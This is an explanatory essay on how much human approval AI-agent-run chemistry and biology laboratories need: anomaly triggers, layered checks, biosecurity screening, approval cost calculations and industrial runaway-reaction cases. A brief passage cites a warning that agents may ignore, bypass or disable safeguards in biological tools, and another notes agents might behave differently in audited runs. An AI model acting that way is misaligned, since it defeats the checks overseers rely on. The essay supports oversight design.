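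A surprising result can be a warning even when it isn't a failure. Suppose the surrogate model predicts a yield of 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement adds noise with another standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. A yield of 48 per cent is then 3.3 standard deviations below the prediction, and a trigger set at 3 would pause the campaign. The trigger should also respond to unexpectedly high yields, since a result of 76 per cent could be a discovery or a by-product hidden under the product's peak. Even if the model is right, the trigger will fire by chance in about one in eight 50-run campaigns. A model with little data has wide uncertainty, so the trigger rarely fires early in a campaign, when many instrument faults first appear.

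Checking how far a proposed run is from earlier ones is useful at that stage, but it conflicts with the optimizer's exploration. A trigger on every unfamiliar combination of settings would stop most early runs. Limiting the trigger to settings that affect a hazard, such as temperature and concentration, makes more sense because the agent can still try distant values of harmless settings.

Dai, Chan and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago tested a prompt triggered by falling performance in a real campaign (*Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, 2025). They were looking for the best way to coat a surface with a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. Their robot, Polybot, could vary the coating speed, the temperature, the solution concentration and the width of tiny grooves in the surface, which gave 4,320 combinations.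 It began with 21 sets of conditions spread across that space, and then Bayesian optimization took over.

Software that the team calls an "AI advisor" tracked performance after each result, compared several prediction models and estimated which settings mattered most. Performance rose for 12 trials and then levelled off. The advisor flagged the change and suggested replacing the Gaussian process with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The researchers did so and also narrowed the ranges of the settings. About 20 trials later, Polybot found a film roughly 30 per cent better than the best one from the Gaussian process. The best film of the 64-trial campaign performed two and a half times as well as films made by the usual spin-coating method.

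Dai and colleagues also continued with the Gaussian process for comparison, and its performance kept falling, which supports the change of model. The comparison doesn't show that a person had to make that change, because the advisor had already recommended the random forest and software could have switched to it automatically. It also doesn't show how much the human choice of narrower ranges helped, because both models searched those ranges.

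In *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, Chan says that information mostly flows one way, from the advisor to people who "take optional actions". Optional responses are enough when the worst outcome is a series of mediocre films. A trigger that guards against a hazard has to stop new runs until somebody answers, and the approval also has to cover what happens to the run already under way. Stopping the next injection is easy, but a hot reaction may need cooling and stirring for hours after the campaign has paused.

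Microsoft's CLIO instead relies on the agent to recognise when its tools or assumptions are failing and to change course. Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues call this ability "calibrated deference" in *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*. They tested it in a search for a molecule that stores charge in a water-based battery. CLIO led the design, while chemists made and measured the molecules and commented on the choices.

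After 17 candidates in three rounds, the best molecule improved the redox potential, which helps set a battery's voltage, by 130 millivolts over the published baseline. Measurements then showed that it didn't charge and discharge reversibly, a fault none of the prediction tools had flagged. CLIO proposed several explanations and chose tests to distinguish between them. The tests pointed to the molecule's phosphonate group pairing with potassium ions, and CLIO recommended a sulfonate group instead. The new molecule was much more reversible and kept 90 millivolts of the improvement.

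This recovery is impressive, but chemists were involved throughout, and the fault was plain once they had measured it. The campaign didn't test whether CLIO would have stopped by itself during an unattended night, or how often it would carry on with a faulty assumption. Fixed triggers are more predictable than an agent's judgement, but an agent can detect problems for which nobody set a threshold, as the contact-angle agent did when it identified a failed measurement as missing data. A laboratory can use both by letting the agent call for a pause at any time but not cancel one.

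### Errors that several checks share

Extra checks help less when they depend on the same information. Safe-SDL describes its layers as independent barriers, but the limits, the simulation and the controller could all use the same figure for the heat of a reaction. In the heat-producing example, that figure was 150 kilojoules per mole, which gives a run at 54 °C and 1.2 moles per litre a calculated worst case of just under 160 °C. The run passes the joint limit, and would also pass a simulation that used the same figure. If the reaction really gives off 200 kilojoules per mole, the worst case is about 195 °C, an increase that uses up the 20 °C margin and takes the reaction 15 °C above the temperature at which the product decomposes.

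Every layer can miss a hazard that nobody has encoded. If the chemists don't know that two reagents form an unstable by-product, the list of incompatible chemicals won't include the pair, and the simulation won't produce the by-product. A language model might recognise the risk from similar reactions, but it might not if the chemistry is new.

A correctly designed check can still fail if its sensor is faulty. If a probe reads 10 °C low, a controller meant to keep a mixture below 160 °C will let it reach 170 °C. Chemical measurements can fail in a similar way. Safe-SDL describes a synthesis in which an automated system made both the intended product and a ring-shaped by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. A second mass spectrometer would have had the same limitation. The remedy was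 to add NMR, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass by their structure.

Wrong assumptions about noise and steepness are harder to find from inside a campaign. A laboratory can estimate noise by repeating a few runs, but the estimate may not hold in a hotter or more concentrated region where no runs have been repeated. Steepness is harder to check, because runs in the safe region can show that the assumed L is too low but never that it is high enough. Suppose that between 40 and 60 °C the margin never shrinks by more than 1.5 K per degree, so an L of 2 looks cautious. If a second reaction starts at 65 °C and makes the margin shrink by 5 K per degree, a margin of 20 K at 60 °C falls to 12.5 K at 65 °C and to −12.5 K at 70 °C, a temperature that SafeOpt has already admitted using L = 2. A heat measurement on a very small sample, taken up to 70 °C before the campaign, could reveal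 the second reaction without anyone having to guess L.

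## How should the level of approval be chosen for a given campaign?

A laboratory with sound limits and working automatic checks still has to decide which runs a person should review before they start. People who build these systems mostly agree that scientists should set the aims and agents can handle routine steps, but they disagree about who should make the decisions in between.

Liu and colleagues in Toronto argue that an agent's autonomy should come from defining where it may act, not from giving it free control of the hardware, and that people should handle only exceptions. They reason that choosing the next measurement requires expertise after every result, which uses up a specialist's time on small, repeated judgements. Their argument depends on exceptions reaching a person, which the team has not yet tested.

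Le Cong of Stanford University prefers a stricter default. He recommends instructing the agent that "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval", and he would leave judgements about risk, such as whether to edit a human gene, to people. Still, he told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that scientists should set the destination but needn't always drive, like passengers in a driverless car.

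How much Cong's rule restricts an agent depends on how specific the protocol is. If the protocol gives the temperature as "40 to 100 °C", the agent can pick 73 °C without asking, and the rule amounts to campaign approval. If it says "73 °C", a change to 74 °C needs a signature, which is close to per-run approval. The rule is most useful for actions nobody thought to list, such as skipping a calibration. As with any safety limit, software outside the agent should enforce it too. Cong's comparison with cars makes agent-run laboratories look better proven than they are. Cong cites a crash rate 68 per cent lower for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers, but agent-run campaigns are too new to have a comparable record.

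*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) takes a middle position, in which agents help to plan and coordinate experiments while people check the results and make the "high-consequence decisions". Each laboratory still has to work out which decisions those are, and in biology that often depends on facts that aren't among a run's settings.

### AutoDNA and the biosecurity objection

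AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has become a test case for critics who want more oversight. Wu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2026. Its agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment, plan the work and coordinate the instruments. In demonstrations, AutoDNA optimized DNA synthesis, stored a digital message in DNA and recovered the message by sequencing.

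Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations used no cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work with the system.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature* that someone who sets up an operation like this is no longer in the loop and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments. They seem to agree on what such a laboratory needs, but not on whether it should already have it.

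Requiring more approvals would not alone prevent dangerous experiments. AutoDNA simulates its instrument code before running it, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. James Zou, in a commentary published with the paper, distinguishes this operational safety from biosecurity. A dangerous experiment can pass the simulation and run without error. Turner therefore wants a separate assessment of the proposed work, along with access controls and records of who authorized it. A reviewer who approves every run but checks only volumes and temperatures would also miss the danger.

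### What is in the tube?

Suppose an assay's approved limits allow 1 to 3 microlitres of DNA, a temperature of 25 to 37 °C and an incubation of 2 to 20 hours. The same settings could be used whether the DNA encodes a harmless fluorescent protein or a toxin. Narrower ranges wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't restrict which DNA is used.

University biosafety committees already treat a change of material differently from a change of settings. Under the University of Montana's *Research and Activity Requiring Review and Approval from the IBC*, the biosafety officer or the committee's chair can often approve a minor amendment, such as a new strain of an approved organism or a revised procedure that adds no risk. The latter would cover most changes of incubation temperature. A new species, infectious agent or transgene (a gene from another organism) goes to the full committee. LSU Health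 New Orleans' *Modifications to an Approved Protocol* makes almost the same distinction. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* forbids using one approval to cover unrelated projects and requires a separate submission for new biological agents or research objectives.

These committees work slowly compared with an agent. Montana asks for amendments at least 30 days before they take effect, and an agent could finish several campaigns in that time. Before the campaign starts, a laboratory should therefore try to list every organism, sequence and target it might need. The agent could then choose freely from the list, and anything else would wait for someone qualified to judge it.

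A list doesn't work when the agent is optimizing a sequence. A protein of 200 amino acids has about 9 billion variants with exactly three substitutions. A person could not read them all, but could approve the starting protein, the maximum number of changes and a program that screens each proposed sequence. Similarity to the starting protein is also a poor guide, since a single substitution can change what a protein does.

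Screening has gaps too. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a US bill, introduced in February, that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Analysts warn that programs that look for similarity to known sequences may miss new designs that work the same way. A laboratory that makes its own DNA may not place any orders, so it needs its own screen.

The location of that screen matters because agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual biological tools, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests extra authorization, logging and human review. In an automated laboratory, the service that starts DNA synthesis would be a good place for the screen, provided that the agent can't change that service.

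### When does a signature pay for itself?

Many harms are less serious, such as spoiled reagents or a broken pump, and a laboratory can compare their cost with the cost of reviewing runs. Let c be the cost of reviewing one run, p the chance that a proposed run is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful run goes ahead. Suppose that the limits and software catch a share q0 of harmful runs, and that adding a reviewer raises this share to q1. The expected loss per run is then p × L × (1 − q0) without the reviewer and p × L × (1 − q1) with them. The difference is what the reviewer saves, so per-run approval pays when

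c < p × L × (q1 − q0).

If ten minutes of a chemist's time costs $20, one run in 1,000 is harmful, and review raises the share of harmful runs caught from 0.3 to 0.5, reviewing a run breaks even if a harmful run would lose 20 / (0.001 × 0.2) = $100,000. The table shows how the break-even loss changes with the assumptions. All values are illustrative.

| Situation | c | p | q0 | q1 | Break-even loss |
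|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $20 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.50 | $100,000 |
| Waiting adds $20 a run | $40 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.50 | $200,000 |
| Tired reviewer | $20 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.35 | $400,000 |
| Better software | $20 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $670,000 |
| Riskier runs | $20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 | $10,000 |

Waiting for approval can easily cost as much as the reviewer's reading time. Approving each run added almost a week to the 50-run campaign described earlier. If a week of idle equipment costs the laboratory $1,000, the delay adds about another $20 to the cost of each run.

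Fatigue and automation bias both lower q1. A tired reviewer still takes time but catches less, so the loss has to be four times larger to justify the same ten minutes. If technicians check the bench less carefully because they assume the reviewer has done it, q1 could even fall below q0, and per-run approval would then do harm however large the loss.

Better software also weakens the case for a reviewer. In the fourth row, the reviewer catches about 30 per cent of what the software misses, much as in the first row, but the software misses far less. This doesn't apply to a reviewer who can see things the software can't detect, such as a cloudy solution.

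Planting faulty proposals in the queue, as suggested earlier, gives only a rough estimate of q1. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. If q0 is 30 per cent, the reviewer might be adding a great deal or nothing.

### A clean record of 133 batches

The chance of harm is even harder to estimate, because serious accidents are rare. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a company that made a petrol additive. In July 2005, at batch 42, T2 increased its batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of any further hazard analysis. The reactor exploded during batch 175, in December 2007, killing four people and injuring 32.

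Before that day, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size without an explosion. If the risk were the same for every batch and independent between batches, that record would rule out only a risk above about 2.2 per cent per batch, with 95 per cent confidence. A 2.2 per cent risk is 22 times the value of p in the starting example, and it would lower the break-even loss from $100,000 to about $4,500. To show with the same confidence that p is below 0.001, a laboratory would need about 3,000 runs without harm, far more than most campaigns contain. Even those runs would be weak evidence about the next campaign if the chemistry or equipment changed.

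The loss can also be enormous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) covers an explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. The plant was making a caramel colouring that it produced routinely. The explosion killed two people and caused about $40 million in property damage. Counting only the property damage, a $20 review that raised the share of harmful runs caught by 0.2 would save more than it cost if more than one run in 400,000 were this harmful.

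Nobody can estimate a risk that small from a campaign's own results, and deaths should not be weighed against ten minutes of a chemist's time. The formula suits losses that a laboratory could recover from. If a hazard could kill someone, the laboratory needs to measure it and set fixed limits before the first run, whatever the formula's result.

### Between one approval and hundreds

A laboratory can also choose from several arrangements between campaign approval and per-run approval. Some have been partly tested, while others are proposals that borrow from related work.

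| Arrangement | Suits | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the first runs singly, then release the rest | Faults in the set-up | Partly tried: the RoboChem-Flex operator saw a sample request, then released 20 runs |
| Approve each round | Equipment that does many runs at once | Partly tried: people watched each round of one Liverpool campaign |
| Approve automatically near examined conditions | Hazards that change smoothly | Proposal, based on the idea behind SafeOpt |
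| Audit a random sample | Cheap mistakes that leave evidence | Proposal, similar to post-approval checks in animal research |
| Approve the selection rule | Agents that write their rule as code | Proposal; CARE tested such rules on stored data, without human approval |

Approving the first runs individually catches mistakes that affect every run, such as a wrong unit or a missing measurement protocol. It is less likely to catch occasional faults. A fault that affects one run in 20 has only a 23 per cent chance of appearing in the first five. It also cannot catch drift that begins after individual approval ends, so the campaign needs triggers that can bring a person back.

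Approving each round spreads the cost of a review over several runs. If reviewing 16 proposals takes half an hour and costs $60, the break-even loss falls from $100,000 to $18,750, assuming the reviewer catches as many faults as before. Even if the reviewer raises the share of faults caught by only half as much, the break-even loss falls to $37,500.

If software automatically approves runs near examined conditions, it might allow a run whose temperature is within 5 °C, and whose concentration is within 10 per cent, of a run that a person has examined. It should measure this distance from the examined runs, not from every completed run. Otherwise, a series of small steps, like the twelve increases of 5 per cent, could take the campaign far from any conditions a person has examined.

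This arrangement works well when the risk is concentrated in a few runs. Suppose nine-tenths of the runs are close to examined conditions and have a 0.01 per cent chance of harm, while the rest are further away and have a 0.91 per cent chance. The average chance of harm is still one in 1,000. With the other values from the starting example, approval breaks even at a loss of $1 million for the nearby runs and about $11,000 for the distant ones. Reviewing only the distant runs would take a tenth of the time and cover 91 per cent of the expected harm.

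An audit takes little effort and doesn't delay anything. If five runs in 100 are faulty, an audit of ten chosen at random has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one faulty run, and an audit of 20 has a 68 per cent chance, though the auditor still has to recognise the fault. Choosing the runs at random after they finish also prevents the agent from behaving differently in the runs that someone will check.

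A person can approve a selection rule only if they can read it. *CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 write the rule as a program that scores every untested condition. A separate procedure, which uses no language model, combines several conventional rankings to pick a default run. CARE can refine the program's top choice, and a fixed formula then decides whether that alternative replaces the default. CARE stores the program, both candidates and the decision before it reveals the result, so an auditor can see what information the system had when it chose.

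The team tested CARE on stored results from eight reaction-optimization tasks, one with simulated yields. On every task, after five starting runs and ten chosen ones, CARE came closer on average to the best available condition than the default procedure or any of the standard optimizers. The default procedure alone finished 3 to 12 points further from the best result than CARE did, on a scale where 100 points separate the worst condition from the best. A laboratory that insisted on a completely fixed rule might lose about that much.

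CARE's rule is hard to approve because it keeps changing. CARE used an average of 6.5 different programs for ten choices on one of the two tasks with full records, and 7 on the other, so approving every program would require a person's approval almost as often as approving every run. Keeping the first program would avoid this, but when a program chose the runs by itself, doing so lowered results by 2 to 7 points on three tasks and did not lower them on a fourth.

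A person could also approve the fixed parts of CARE (the list of conditions, the default procedure and the formula that compares the two candidates), then review only the runs in which the program overrode the default. That happened in 88 of 600 decisions on the two tasks, or once or twice in a ten-run campaign. But an override isn't a sign of danger, and the default can also pick a hazardous run. CARE's tests didn't cover safety, so its rules would still need to work within chemical limits.

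### A plate already prepared

Suppose that on a plate like Toronto's, where the reactions are already over, one choice in ten is poor and each poor choice wastes $50 of instrument time. With the same values of q0 and q1, a reviewer saves 0.1 × $50 × 0.2 = $1 per run, far less than the $20 each review costs, so one approval for the campaign is enough. The reviewer's time is better spent checking the contents of the wells, the objective and the budget, then auditing a few measurements afterwards.

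Approving each run becomes worthwhile if the samples are scarce. If a vial from a patient holds enough for one injection and would cost $5,000 to replace, the reviewer saves $100 a run.

Timing can instead favor broader approval. Liu and colleagues suggest testing their system on studies of reaction speed, in which the agent decides when to take a sample. Waiting ten minutes for a signature could mean missing the moment of interest, so a person would have to approve a timing rule in advance.

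### A small flow reaction with known hazards

For a flow reactor that holds a few millilitres, chemists can measure the heat of reaction and the decomposition temperature beforehand. Software can then cap waste and enforce a joint limit on temperature and concentration, as in the thermal example. The remaining risks are mostly damaged equipment and lost time.

Suppose one run in 100 would block the reactor and cost $5,000 in repairs and lost work. If reviewing each run raises the share of these faults caught by 20 percentage points, it saves an average of 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.2 = $10 per run but costs $20. Reviewing a block of 15 runs costs $40 and saves an average of $75, even if it raises the share caught by only 10 points. It would be sensible to approve the first two or three runs individually, because the first faults on RoboChem-Flex were in the measurement settings, and then to approve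 runs in blocks.

A block of experiments approved to run overnight should stay close to conditions that someone has examined, and repeated failures should trigger a review. New materials or a larger reactor should still need separate approval. If the robot stores an unfamiliar intermediate, the hazards are no longer fully known, so the laboratory should go back to approving each run until it has tested the material.

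### An unfamiliar exothermic reaction at a larger scale

When a reaction that gives off heat is moved to a larger vessel, approval alone may add almost nothing. T2 had a process operator at the controls for every batch, and a chemist and a chemical engineer owned the company. None of them recognised that the reaction could run away so violently. If they had signed a form before each batch, q1 would probably have been about the same as q0.

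T2's chemist had tested the process in a one-litre glass reactor and reported that the temperature never went above 193 °C. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory heat the same recipe in small sealed cells. A second, more energetic reaction between the sodium and the solvent appeared above about 199 °C, about six degrees higher than the original tests had reached.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, warns in *Chemical reactor safety* against testing unknown reactions by heating them in a full-size vessel, because the heat may overwhelm the vessel's protection. Small-scale tests should come before any campaign approval and go beyond the highest temperature the mixture could reach if cooling failed. Testing only the temperatures at which the agent will work would repeat T2's mistake.

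After those tests, each increase in volume should need its own approval. At a new volume, the agent should only propose runs, and someone who has the heat data should approve each one. An unexpected rise in temperature should stop the work until somebody has explained it. Three of T2's first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and the company changed the recipe from batch to batch without isolating the cause.

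The laboratory should release the agent once the measured heat and cooling match the calculations at the new volume, with enough spare cooling for a fault. If it can't meet that condition, it should stay at the smaller scale. A run count is a worse condition because, as T2's 133 batches show, even 20 uneventful runs would prove little.

The test results also have to reach the next reviewer. Managers at the Louisville plant obtained information in 2012 about how one of their products could react, but poor documentation and missing hazard reviews contributed to its loss. The reactor that exploded had an emergency relief system a quarter of the size it needed. A laboratory can guard against losing such information by attaching the heat measurements to the approval, so that anyone who wants to raise the volume has to open them first.
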